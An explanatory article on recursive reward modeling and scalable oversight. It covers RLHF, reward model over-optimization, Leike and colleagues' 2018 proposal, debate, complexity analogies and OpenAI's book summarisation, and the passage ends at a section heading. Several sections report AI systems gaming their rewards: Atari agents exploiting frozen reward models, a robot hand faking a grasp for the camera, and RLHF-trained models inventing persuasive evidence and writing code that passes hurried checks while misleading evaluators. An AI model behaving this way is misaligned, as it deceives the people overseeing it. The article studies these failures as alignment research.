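# Recursive reward modeling: using AI assistants to evaluate their successors

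## Training AI from human judgement, and where it fails

Recursive reward modeling (RRM) is a proposal for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot judge on their own. Leike, Krueger and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind put it forward in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). It extends reward modeling, a simpler technique in which people judge what an AI system does and the system learns to do more of what they approve. In RRM, each system trained this way helps people judge the next one. The motivation for RRM is that reward modeling works well on some tasks but fails in a particular way on others.

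### Learning a reward from comparisons

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. An *agent* is a program that repeatedly receives an observation from its environment, such as a screen image, and takes an action, such as a joystick movement. Its *policy* is the rule that assigns probabilities to the next action based on everything observed and done so far. The agent also receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. For a chatbot, the language model is the policy, and the reward depends on the answer it writes.

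In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but most useful work has no score. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a well-scrambled egg in terms of a robot's sensor readings, and a formula that comes close will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what the cook wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, instead learned the reward from human judgements. Earlier researchers had also trained agents on human ratings, but on much simpler tasks. The 2017 work made the approach practical with deep neural networks and a manageable amount of human time.

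Their method runs three processes side by side:

1. The agent acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to raise the reward predicted by a second neural network, the *reward model*.
2. The software picks pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, one to two seconds long. A person marks which clip is better, or calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. Ordinary supervised learning refits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far, and the agent goes on training against the updated version.

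Step 3 needs some way of getting from "this one is better" to a numerical score. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies it. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the total rewards that the reward model assigns to the two clips. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}}$$

and the loss, the quantity that fitting makes as small as possible, is the sum over all comparisons of

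$$-\mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) - \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1)$$

Here $\mu_1$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip and 0 if they chose the second, $\mu_2$ is the reverse, and both are one half for a tie.

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. If they pick B, the fitting step raises B's score and lowers A's. If the scores move to 1.6 for A and 1.4 for B, the probability of B rises to 0.45 and the loss drops to 0.80. Only the difference between the scores matters, as with Elo ratings in chess, so adding ten to both changes nothing.

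On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons came close to the performance of agents trained on the true reward. With 5,500 human comparisons, agents learned a good deal on most of the seven Atari games, but the Q\*bert agent never got past the first level. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time, a task with no reward formula, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model scored the rest.

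This recipe is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became the main way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. People compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains to score well on the reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common addition, a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself.

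### Over-optimization

The penalty is there because a reward model is only an estimate, fitted to a limited number of comparisons. An agent that trains against it for long enough tends to find where the estimate is wrong. This can lead to over-optimization, in which the reward model's score rises while true quality falls.

The clearest early demonstration is again from Atari. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games using an expert's demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons. The agents had no access to the game score, but the experimenters used it to check the learned reward. They then froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the old one in any game, even though learning from a finished reward model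 ought to have been easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it found loopholes in the frozen reward model that raised its learned reward while its game score collapsed.

Loopholes did not last when annotators kept comparing clips of the agent's play throughout training. Once an exploit became common, it appeared in the clips, the annotator marked it down, and the next update to the reward model closed the loophole. Christiano and colleagues had seen the same pattern with Pong in 2017. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and repeated the same rally forever.

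Fresh feedback works against exploits, at least in Atari, but only if whoever labels the clips recognises them as exploits. In most of the runs by Ibarz and colleagues, the "annotator" was a program that preferred whichever clip had earned more real points, so the setup guaranteed this condition.

Language models show the same curve. The textbook cites work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that optimizing against one reward model eventually lowers performance as measured by a stronger one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but helps less each time. In a recent case described in *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points after training on a proxy reward. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously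 got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and gained citations and legal phrasing.

Over-optimization is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers perfectly, so picking the top-scoring answer from ever larger samples does no harm. The damage comes from errors that favour some behaviours over others, and a systematic weakness in the people who make the comparisons is an obvious source of them.

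### What people cannot judge

Anyone can tell a good backflip from a bad one, but Leike and colleagues list results that people can't judge as easily. Machine code is too technical, a corporate network or a folded protein is too complex, the internal activations of a neural network contain too many numbers, and the effects of releasing a new gene into an ecosystem arrive too late. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) illustrates the problem of delay with economic policy. A person might judge a policy by watching growth for several years, but an agent that needs many rounds of feedback can't learn much when each round takes that long.

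Reward modeling trains an agent to do what people approve of, but when work is long, technical or slow to show results, their approval is not a reliable guide to quality. Recursive reward modeling is meant to overcome this limit. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object while people judged it from flat images. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping. Casper and colleagues count bad viewing angles and tired annotators among the problems that better practice could fix. They class two others as fundamental, meaning that no version of RLHF fully removes them: people cannot evaluate hard tasks well, and people can be misled.

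Flattery is a common form of the second failure. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews evidence that human raters tend to favour answers that match their beliefs, and notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering.

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising AI on tasks that unaided humans cannot judge reliably. The term goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which focused mainly on the scarcity of human attention. A harder problem is that people may be unable to judge some tasks reliably even when they give them enough attention.

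Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this with human evaluators. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers with access to the story had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Both tasks had known correct answers. For the story task, the experimenters tried two reward models, one fitted to judgements of that task and one fitted to general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they checked whether the code passed the two easiest tests, as a stand-in for a hurried human check.

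| Task and training reward | Change in human approval after RLHF | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the model was correct. The evaluators did not put in less effort either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. On the stories, the trained model invented more convincing evidence. On programming, it wrote tangled code that passed the few tests the evaluators wrote but failed the full test suite.

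*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* became a standard citation for the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, but that claim now looks much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training cut off the stories so early that about 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models never received the stories. Since the model usually could not work out the answer and the reward models could not check it, training could improve little except how convincing the answers sounded.

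Chandna and colleagues then reran the general-reward version with a newer model and gave both sides the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, it learned almost nothing, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original effect depended on more than the cuts. They repeated one of the three setups and did not rerun the human part. Wen's team replied that they had left the information out deliberately, since real evaluators often lack the time to check a long source.

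The human results probably still show that people in a hurry approve more wrong answers when training has made those answers persuasive, but they are poor evidence of how often normal RLHF has this effect. Neither study trained an agent that has the whole story against a judge that does not, which is the combination that matters most for RRM.

### Evaluating is often easier than producing

Any remedy has to start from something people can still do. Leike and colleagues start from the premise that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. A route-planning puzzle illustrates it well: find a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Known methods can take exponentially long to find such a trip, while checking a proposed one is quick. (Leike gathered further evidence for the premise later, at OpenAI.)

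Judging an answer is not always easier than producing one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, observe that if AlphaZero, a program with superhuman strength at the board game Go, proposes a single move, only a player of about the same strength can say whether it is good. Leike and colleagues concede that yes-or-no questions are another exception, but they argue that judging becomes easier than answering once the user also asks for an explanation, because explanations are easier to check than to write. Asking for an explanation may not be enough, however. In the story task of Wen and colleagues, every answer came with an argument, and the arguments were a large part of what misled people.

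Two schemes from 2018 tried to extend human judgement further, and RRM borrows from both. *Iterated amplification*, Paul Christiano's general scheme, alternates between making a trusted system stronger with help and training a new system to match the result. In the version Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested, a person is meant to split a hard question into easier ones, have copies of the current model answer those, and combine the answers. The model is then trained to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a better helper for the next round. It learned five toy problems, such as finding distances in a network, almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. But in these experiments a hand-written algorithm split the questions, so they do not show whether people can split up real tasks.

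*Debate* is a training game in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human judges which is right. For example, one proposes Alaska for a holiday and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only the point where the argument ends. This also allows a novice to judge the Go move, since two strong programs can play the game out and the novice can count the score. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter. They tested debate on images of handwritten digits, with a simple classifier as the judge. The classifier named the right digit 88.9% of the time when given six pixels chosen by the debaters, compared with 59.4% when given six pixels chosen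 at random.

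## The 2018 proposal: each agent helps evaluate the next

Recursive reward modeling uses ordinary reward modeling as its basic step, but from the second round on, the previous round's agent helps the person compare the new agent's results. Leike and colleagues describe this in about two pages of a much longer paper. Most of the rest covers obstacles to reward modeling in general, such as over-optimization, and possible remedies.

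### What the proposal assumes

The approach rests on two assumptions. One is that a machine can learn what a user wants accurately enough. Leike and colleagues find this plausible because most people can work out what others want, and because machine learning systems have already learned concepts that nobody can define, such as what makes something a picture of a cat. Some wishes may have no precise definition, in which case a machine can only learn them. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks make mistakes on inputs altered to mislead them and do badly on unfamiliar ones, but they don't think this contradicts the assumption.

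The other assumption is that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. "Easier" could mean less labour, less effort or fewer insights. Within a single round, this lets people train an agent to do things they can't do themselves. Across rounds, it is supposed to make the helper's job smaller than the job it helps with.

RRM is meant for tasks whose results people can't judge unaided. For the recursion to work, judging those results must be easier than producing them, and people must also be able to judge the help they get with evaluation, either alone or with further help that meets the same condition.

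### The procedure

Write $A_k$ for the agent at level $k$ and $R_k$ for its reward model. The procedure then goes as follows:

1. A person compares outputs of $A_1$ without any help. $R_1$ learns to predict these comparisons, and $A_1$ trains to score well on $R_1$.
2. The person compares outputs of $A_2$ with the help of $A_1$. $R_2$ learns to predict these assisted comparisons, and $A_2$ trains to score well on $R_2$.
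3. At level $k$, the person compares outputs of $A_k$ with the help of $A_{k-1}$, and everything else stays the same.

$A_1$ and $A_2$ have different tasks, so $A_1$ isn't just a weaker version of $A_2$. If $A_2$ designs bridges, $A_1$ does something that helps a person judge a bridge design, such as working out the load on each beam. So anyone who wants to use RRM has to start from the task they care about and work backwards to find out what $A_1$ should do.

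A helper might supply background information, summarize a large amount of material, interpret what goes on inside $A_k$'s network, or solve a sub-problem that the person has split off. Its task has to be simpler than $A_k$'s, and its domain narrower. If a helper assisted with judging novels by writing a rival novel for comparison, the person would need help with judging the rival, then help with judging that help, and would never reach anything they could check without help. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike called it crucial that there is a bottom level where a human can simply look at the result and give feedback.

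Training the agents one after another is easier to think about, but Leike and colleagues suspect that training them all together would work better. A summariser trained only on published novels may do badly on the strange drafts of a half-trained novelist. If the two train at the same time, the summariser practises on those drafts. The agents could also share parameters, or even be copies of one agent that play different roles in an adversarial game. That would save a lot of computation but make the helper less independent, since a network that reviews its own work may well miss the mistakes it is prone to make.

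With each added level, the person does less of the evaluation and gives coarser feedback. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which each manager evaluates only the people who report to them, and raises or lowers their salaries accordingly. Other teams help with these evaluations, and the managers' own ratings depend on how their teams perform. The user of RRM would be involved in every part of such a company, teaching the employees their jobs, teaching the managers how to evaluate, and giving the chief executive instructions. If all the employees are very competent, the company can solve problems that no single person could solve or even evaluate in a reasonable time. That condition is hard to meet, and in RRM it has to hold for every agent.

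### A novel in two levels

One of the paper's two main examples is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading a whole novel for every comparison would be slow and expensive, so an assistant summarises the plot and character development, checks spelling and grammar, and assesses how well the prose flows. Most educated people could do any of these jobs. Each is simpler than writing the book because it concerns one aspect of it and requires writing far less text.

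Leike and colleagues don't specify the details. The table fills them in for the plot alone, using invented numbers. A novel has 30 chapters of ten pages each, and $A_1$ writes half a page about each chapter.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | $A_1$, the summariser | $A_2$, the novelist |
| What the person reads | One chapter and two summaries of it | $A_1$'s chapter summaries of two novels |
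| What the person decides | Which summary is better | Which novel has the better plot |
| What the reward model learns from | Chapters, pairs of summaries and the person's choices ($R_1$) | Pairs of novels and the person's choices ($R_2$) |
| What the agent trains on | Scores from $R_1$ | Scores from $R_2$ |

For each comparison at level 2, the person reads 30 pages instead of 600. $R_2$ takes the full novels as input and learns to predict which one the person will prefer after reading the summaries. Once $R_2$ predicts well, $A_2$ can write and improve any number of drafts without a person reading even their summaries.

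The weak point is that the person's verdict is only as good as the summaries. If $A_1$ tends to gloss over plot holes, $A_2$ learns that they don't lower its reward. Leike and colleagues consider it an important open question whether such mistakes grow or die out from level to level.

The other main example is an agent that runs a series of experiments and writes a research paper about them. A second agent reviews the paper. It checks whether the experiments were done correctly, whether the text reflects the results accurately, and whether the whole thing is clear, novel and interesting. Here Leike and colleagues can point to real life, where peer reviewers routinely assess work that took far more expertise and labour to produce. (Peer reviewers also miss a good deal, which is less encouraging.)

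### From a chain to a tree

The setup described so far has one helper per level, but the verdict on a research paper depends on several things. In the slides *Scalable agent alignment*, Leike (2019) broke that verdict into a checklist with lines such as "well-written", "novel", "experiments correct" and "proofs correct". A separate evaluation helper fills in each line, and the person gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down based on the completed list. If the helpers need helpers of their own, the chain of agents becomes a tree.

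In the interview, Leike gave the example of an agent that designs computer chips. Its output is a giant schematic that even an expert in chip design couldn't understand. But the expert knows what they want from a chip, such as many operations per second and good thermal properties. A separate agent helps evaluate each of these. One might produce a benchmark result for the chip's speed, and another might write a document about its thermal properties. If the expert can't evaluate that document alone, they split the evaluation into further tasks, and keep splitting until they reach tasks whose results they can judge directly. Training starts with the agents for those tasks, and each higher level begins once the expert is happy with the one below.

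The number of agents grows quickly. With $b$ aspects per evaluation and $d$ levels, counting the main agent as one level, the tree contains

$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^{d-1}$$

agents. As an illustration, take four aspects and three levels. There is one main agent with 4 helpers, and these have 16 helpers of their own, which makes 21 agents with 21 reward models. With five levels it is 341. Leike guessed that a depth of "three, or five, or something like that" would be enough for a lot of tasks. If each reward model took 5,500 human comparisons, as in the Atari experiments of 2017, three levels would need about 115,000 comparisons and five levels about 1.9 million.

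A real system could probably get by with fewer. Leike described the structure as a tree or a directed acyclic graph, which is a network of one-way links without loops. In such a graph, one helper can serve several agents above it, so a fact-checker that is useful in ten places needs training only once. The main agent trains on the output of a reward model that learns to predict what all the helpers and humans in the tree would conclude, so the agent doesn't have to wait for the whole tree to evaluate each action.

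### Splitting the evaluation

Someone has to list the aspects to evaluate, and Leike and colleagues warn that the list must be exhaustive. If nobody assesses some aspect of the result, the agent may push it in an arbitrary direction. Suppose the chip expert lists speed and heat but forgets manufacturing cost. If expensive materials make a chip faster and cooler, training will drive the cost up for as long as that earns more reward. This is another case of over-optimization, in which the reward is flawed because the list left out cost.

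Leike and colleagues hope to use RRM on this problem as well. One agent, $A_2$, proposes a way to split the evaluation, and another, $A_1$, criticises the proposal by naming what it leaves out. The expert then only has to recognise that manufacturing costs matter once $A_1$ mentions them, which is usually much easier than thinking of them unprompted. The critic doesn't help if it misses an omission or if the expert fails to see why the omission matters. Leike and colleagues also suggest judging a split by its real-world consequences, but for some tasks this would bring back the delays that made direct evaluation hard.

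In the interview a year later, Leike pictured a human expert who knows what they care about essentially hardcoding the splits. Agents would propose splits only for tasks so far beyond people that nobody knows how to break down the evaluation, which he called "very, very far future stuff". That seems sensible, but it also means that early versions of RRM would depend on experts not forgetting anything.

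Even with a complete list of aspects, the person must still combine the answers into one verdict. They must decide how much bad prose a good plot can make up for, and the 2018 paper has no method for this beyond the user's own judgement. For some subjects, breaking the evaluation into smaller tasks may also never produce tasks that people can reliably judge. Leike's example was moral philosophy. A person can judge whether a book on ethics is novel, interesting and intuitive. But real progress in ethics might require readers to change their values in the right direction, and Leike didn't know how anyone would evaluate that.

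### The analogy with logic

Leike and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to think that recursion adds power. They adapted it from Irving and colleagues, who had used it for debate. Let $\varphi(x)$ mean that the person approves of the behaviour $x$. In ordinary reward modeling, the agent searches for an $x$ that makes the following formula true:

$$\exists x.\ \varphi(x)$$

It reads "there is an $x$ such that the person approves of $x$". RRM with two levels corresponds to a formula with another quantifier:

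$$\exists x\ \forall y.\ \varphi(x, y)$$

This one reads "there is an $x$ such that, for every $y$, the person approves of $x$ when they also see $y$", where $x$ comes from $A_2$ and $y$ is the assistance from $A_1$. Each further level adds another quantifier, alternating between "there is" and "for every".

It isn't obvious where "for every" comes from when the helper offers only one $y$. This question came up in the comments on the paper's announcement on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers (Vika (2018), *New safety research agenda*), where one reader asked what the formula would look like for an agent that works out 1+2+3+4 by handing 1+2 and 3+4 to other agents. Leike replied that this was a different scheme. RRM splits up only the evaluation of a task, not the task itself.

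He then gave an example that explains the analogy better than the paper does. In the paper's numbering, $A_2$ proposes a plan $x$, and $A_1$ names the plan's largest weakness $y$. The person decides whether $y$ really is a weakness and how bad it is, then passes or fails the plan. $A_2$ wins if the plan passes, and otherwise $A_1$ wins. If $A_1$ always finds the worst weakness, a plan that passes despite it would also pass despite any other, so the person can learn something about every possible objection by checking only one.

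Irving and colleagues connect formulas of this kind to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If it only has to check an answer that an agent has found, it can handle NP, which includes the round-trip puzzle. Each extra alternation extends this to the next level of a series of classes called the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of alternations can grow with the problem, the judge can handle all of PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

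Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. In a small case, Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She has to say how many are in each half, and she answers four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob points out that the second number is wrong. Alice splits it into two from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16, and Bob objects to the first of these. Two more rounds force Alice to claim that 9 is prime, and the judge only has to notice that 9 is 3 times 3. Doubling the range adds one round, so about 20 rounds would settle a claim about the primes up to a million. A judge who can add and can test one number for primality can therefore rule on a count that would take far too long to do by hand.

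Leike and colleagues draw two lessons from the analogy. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which supports the assumption that checking is easier than solving. Mathematicians can write nearly every statement they care about with a finite number of alternating quantifiers, which suggests that RRM could cover a very wide range of tasks. Both lessons are weak evidence about the tasks that RRM is meant for. The difference between P and NP concerns the hardest cases of problems that have an exact test for a right answer, while whether readers can judge a novel from its summary depends on the readers' abilities.

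Christiano, commenting on Vika's post, made the analogy more exact and explained why it is loose. Finding the action that earns the most from an arbitrary reward function is as hard as any problem in NP. If the reward function can itself call on a perfect solver for NP problems, the search moves up to the next class, and so on. But training doesn't deliver the best possible action at any level. In Leike's example, a real $A_1$ would find some weakness in the plan, perhaps a serious one, but not necessarily the worst. The plan is then tested only against the objection that $A_1$ happened to find, rather than every objection, and can pass because its critic wasn't good enough. Irving and colleagues likewise called their results on debate analogies only, and didn't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

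Theorists kept refining the comparison anyway. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, placed RRM at NP at least. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* proves that it reaches PSPACE, the same class as ordinary debate, and a follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, raised the bound to EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. These are all lower bounds, so they don't contradict each other. A version of debate in which each side can cross-examine the other reaches the still higher class NEXP. But Hubinger added that no real model is arbitrarily strong, so even the difference between NP and NEXP might be minimal in practice.

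### How it differs from its neighbours

Leike and colleagues class RRM as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling instead of imitation. Christiano and colleagues had similar plans for amplification. They used imitation in their experiments, but wrote that for many important applications they would probably learn a reward function from the human and the model's copies working together, and train the model to maximise it.

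Among the methods Leike and colleagues wanted to distinguish from RRM, the most similar is one they call imitating expert reasoning. In their example, an expert estimates how many pineapples there are in Denmark by answering smaller questions: how many people live there, how many pineapples each person eats in a year, and how long a pineapple stays in storage. With made-up answers of six million people, two pineapples a year and two weeks in storage, the estimate is about 460,000. A model learns to ask and answer such questions as the expert does. Its developers can then speed it up by running many copies in parallel, or train another model to give the final answer without the intermediate steps.

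In this scheme the human has to know how to reason their way to an answer, whereas in RRM they only have to say what a good answer looks like, and the agent can get there in any way it likes. Leike and colleagues admit that imitated reasoning should be easier to follow and to trust, because it takes steps that a human would take. Their case for RRM is mostly economic, because a system that reasons like the expert may not be able to compete with one that can find better methods. They want AI to make surprising, brilliant moves that no expert would have made, like AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol.

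RRM can handle long tasks in which it is hard to tell which step led to success, because reinforcement learning leaves that problem to the agent. But RRM trains agents to look further ahead, and Hubinger notes that this gives up the potential safety benefits of short-sighted agents, which care only about their next step and so have no use for long-term schemes.

Debate resembles RRM, and Leike himself said that his plan and its weakness would make a good two-step debate. He also listed a few differences. In RRM, the verdict doesn't have to be a simple win or loss, the human is more closely involved, and the agents can do things other than write text. In the interview, he added that the work at OpenAI and at Ought, a research organisation that studied how to break up reasoning tasks, focused on systems that answer questions, while he wanted to train agents that act in the world.

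Perhaps a bigger difference is how the helper is rewarded. In a debate, both sides defend their own answers. The summariser in the novel example has no stake in which book wins, because its reward depends only on the quality of its summaries. A critic that is rewarded whenever the plan fails does have a stake and may exaggerate. RRM allows both arrangements, and the paper doesn't settle which is better.

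Recursive reward modeling also gives the person more to read than debate does, which takes longer. A debate follows a single line of argument, while a tree of evaluation helpers gives the person a report on every aspect. The person can therefore learn about a fault that a debate opponent might not have raised, as long as some helper had the job of looking for it.

Leike and colleagues had two doubts about debate. They weren't sure that telling the truth is easier than lying when statements are hard to check, or that people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Both doubts apply to RRM because its helpers also learn to produce whatever people approve of, and its higher levels deal with results that people find hard to check.

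### Was it new, and can the user be wrong?

Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the Alignment Forum, asked under Vika's announcement whether RRM was simply part of Paul Christiano's research agenda, and pointed to an earlier post in which Christiano had proposed applying reward modeling recursively. If the proposal was the same, Dai was glad that Christiano's agenda would get more resources but disappointed that DeepMind probably had no separate approach. The overlap would matter because two versions of one approach may fail for the same reason, so a second version adds less to the chance of success than an independent approach would.

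Leike answered that he was "not entirely sure". While developing RRM, his team had understood amplification to mean something quite different, which the paper calls imitating expert reasoning. The term now seemed so broad to him that it covered debate and even AlphaGo, and he found it hard to say what it didn't cover.

Christiano then explained that he meant any procedure that alternates between strengthening an agent and training a new one to match it, in the hope that neither step spoils the agent's good behaviour. RRM fits this description, though he understood that its inventors had developed it mostly independently. He didn't think debate obviously fit, but he and Irving both believed that debate and amplification would probably both work or both fail.

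Dai asked again what the paper added to Christiano's earlier post, and nobody in the thread answered directly. This suggests that the recursion wasn't new in November 2018. Leike and colleagues named it, described it in terms of reinforcement learning and connected it to a long list of practical problems that researchers could start working on. They claimed only that the paper as a whole combined existing efforts into one coherent account.

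Dai's other question was about the human's judgement, which all of these schemes treat as the thing to aim for. People are only known to judge sensibly in familiar situations. A very capable agent could change its user's surroundings so much that their judgement stops making sense, and the agent would go on earning reward. Leike agreed that this was an important problem. The human has to either judge soundly or realise when they aren't doing so, and then ask for more help or fall back on some other process. He said that DeepMind was thinking about this, but that the paper dealt only with getting one agent to do what one user wants, which he considered the hardest technical part of the wider problem.

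Dai didn't accept that the two problems could be separated so cleanly. Suppose the user is a machine whose goals are well defined in a narrow range of situations and random everywhere else. An agent that pursues those goals far outside that range follows them exactly, but hardly anyone would say it is doing what the user wants. So it is hard even to define success without an account of how users go wrong. Dai suggested that Leike could take the more modest position of assuming a safe user for now, because the easier problem is good practice, while being open about what remains unsolved.

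The point applies especially to RRM, because at higher levels the person judges less familiar things in more abstract terms and relies on reports from agents trained on that same person's approval.

### What the paper left out

Leike and colleagues wrote that success was not guaranteed and that nobody should read the paper as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. They set aside the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow, how to weigh different users' preferences against each other, and when an agent should disobey. They thought these questions were important but believed their method would work the same way whatever the answers were.

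The paper reports no experiment with RRM. Its results come from the Atari work of Ibarz and colleagues, which used one level of reward modeling and no helpers. In December 2019 Leike still described the recursive part as "only in the idea stage". The trouble was finding a test task that was too hard for people to judge without a helper but easy enough for the AI systems of the day to learn.

One way around this is to handicap the human, and Leike suggested doing so with chess. Suppose no program can tell when a game is over, so a person has to judge whether it is checkmate. A strong player can do this at a glance, but a beginner who knows little more than the rules would be slow. The beginner would find it much easier if a helper coloured in the squares under threat. An agent could then learn to play from the beginner's verdicts. Leike thought the experiment might show how well training copes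 with the beginner's occasional mistakes, but that simpler experiments could show this too. He didn't expect the result to impress anyone, since computers could already play chess.

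## The first assisted evaluators, 2019 to 2022

An assisted evaluator is a human judge together with the AI system that helps them judge. OpenAI made the first serious attempts to build one, using language models instead of the game-playing agents that DeepMind had worked with.

### From games to language models

Leike told the Future of Life Institute in an interview that the prospects of recursive reward modeling depended on two questions. One was how well reward modeling works without recursion, since a tree of reward models can't work if the individual models fail. The other was how errors accumulate from level to level, starting with those of the human labellers at the bottom. His team had not yet done much work on this.

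He thought it would be time for recursion when researchers ran out of tasks that plain reward modeling could handle, or when they found a feasible task that clearly needed splitting. One target he mentioned was for his agents to do most of what a person can do with a mouse and keyboard.

By September 2021 Leike was at OpenAI, where he and Paul Christiano managed the alignment team. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he explained that a few years earlier, the likely route to very capable AI had seemed to be agents trained from scratch in games. Such agents would know little about human values, so their developers would have to teach them nearly everything. Language models instead pick up a lot of this knowledge from their training text, and they had turned out to be surprisingly easy to steer.

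They also made it easier to find a suitable test task. The lack of one had held up experiments in 2019. Books were suitable because reading one takes a person many hours, but a language model of 2021 could already summarise a page.

### Summarising whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise entire books, most of them novels. OpenAI announced the work in *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) as a test of alignment techniques for tasks that are hard to evaluate. Labellers needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it, so ordinary human feedback on whole books would have been extremely expensive.

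The method breaks the job into a tree of smaller summaries:

1. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, or roughly 450 words. An average book yields about 200 passages.
2. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries, and the model summarises the result. This leaves about 20 summaries.
4. The model summarises these in groups of up to eight, and repeats the process until one summary covers the whole book.

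Wu and colleagues call a summary's distance from the original text its *height*. Summaries of passages have height 0, and the summary of a whole book usually has height 3. A single model writes all of them. It also sees earlier summaries of the same height, because a passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense without them.

The model first learns to imitate summaries written by labellers, then is trained with ordinary RLHF. The recursion is in what the labellers read. At height 0, a labeller reads the passage itself. At height 1, a labeller reads the 10 to 13 summaries below, which total at most about 1,700 tokens, instead of the 6,000 to 8,000 tokens of text they cover. At the top, a labeller who has not read the book can compare two summaries of it after reading a few pages. Three comparisons took a total of 10 to 15 minutes. Wu and colleagues estimate that each label would have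 cost more than 50 times as much if labellers had read the books.

In the book project, the model writes each higher summary from the lower ones, and the labeller checks it against them. Unlike the 2018 example of the novelist and the summariser, this method splits up the task as well as its evaluation, which Leike had described in 2018 as a different scheme from RRM. Wu and colleagues call it a case of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. They add that it is also a form of RRM if the lower summaries are meant to help the human evaluate the higher ones.

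Wu and colleagues still needed people to read whole books to evaluate the model's summaries. They chose 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent to be in GPT-3's training data, because the model could recall details from older ones. When given a version of Harry Potter with many of the names changed, it still replaced "you-know-who" with Voldemort. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7.

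More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and more than 15% received a 5. According to KDnuggets' *Scaling human oversight of AI systems for difficult tasks* (2021), human-written summaries received about a 6 on average. The model's summaries were much worse on average. They often read like lists of events, and the labellers most often complained that the model mixed up the characters. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he became president. All six nonfiction books were among the 11 with the highest average ratings, probably because repeated summarizing preserves an argument better than a plot.

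### How mistakes travelled up the tree

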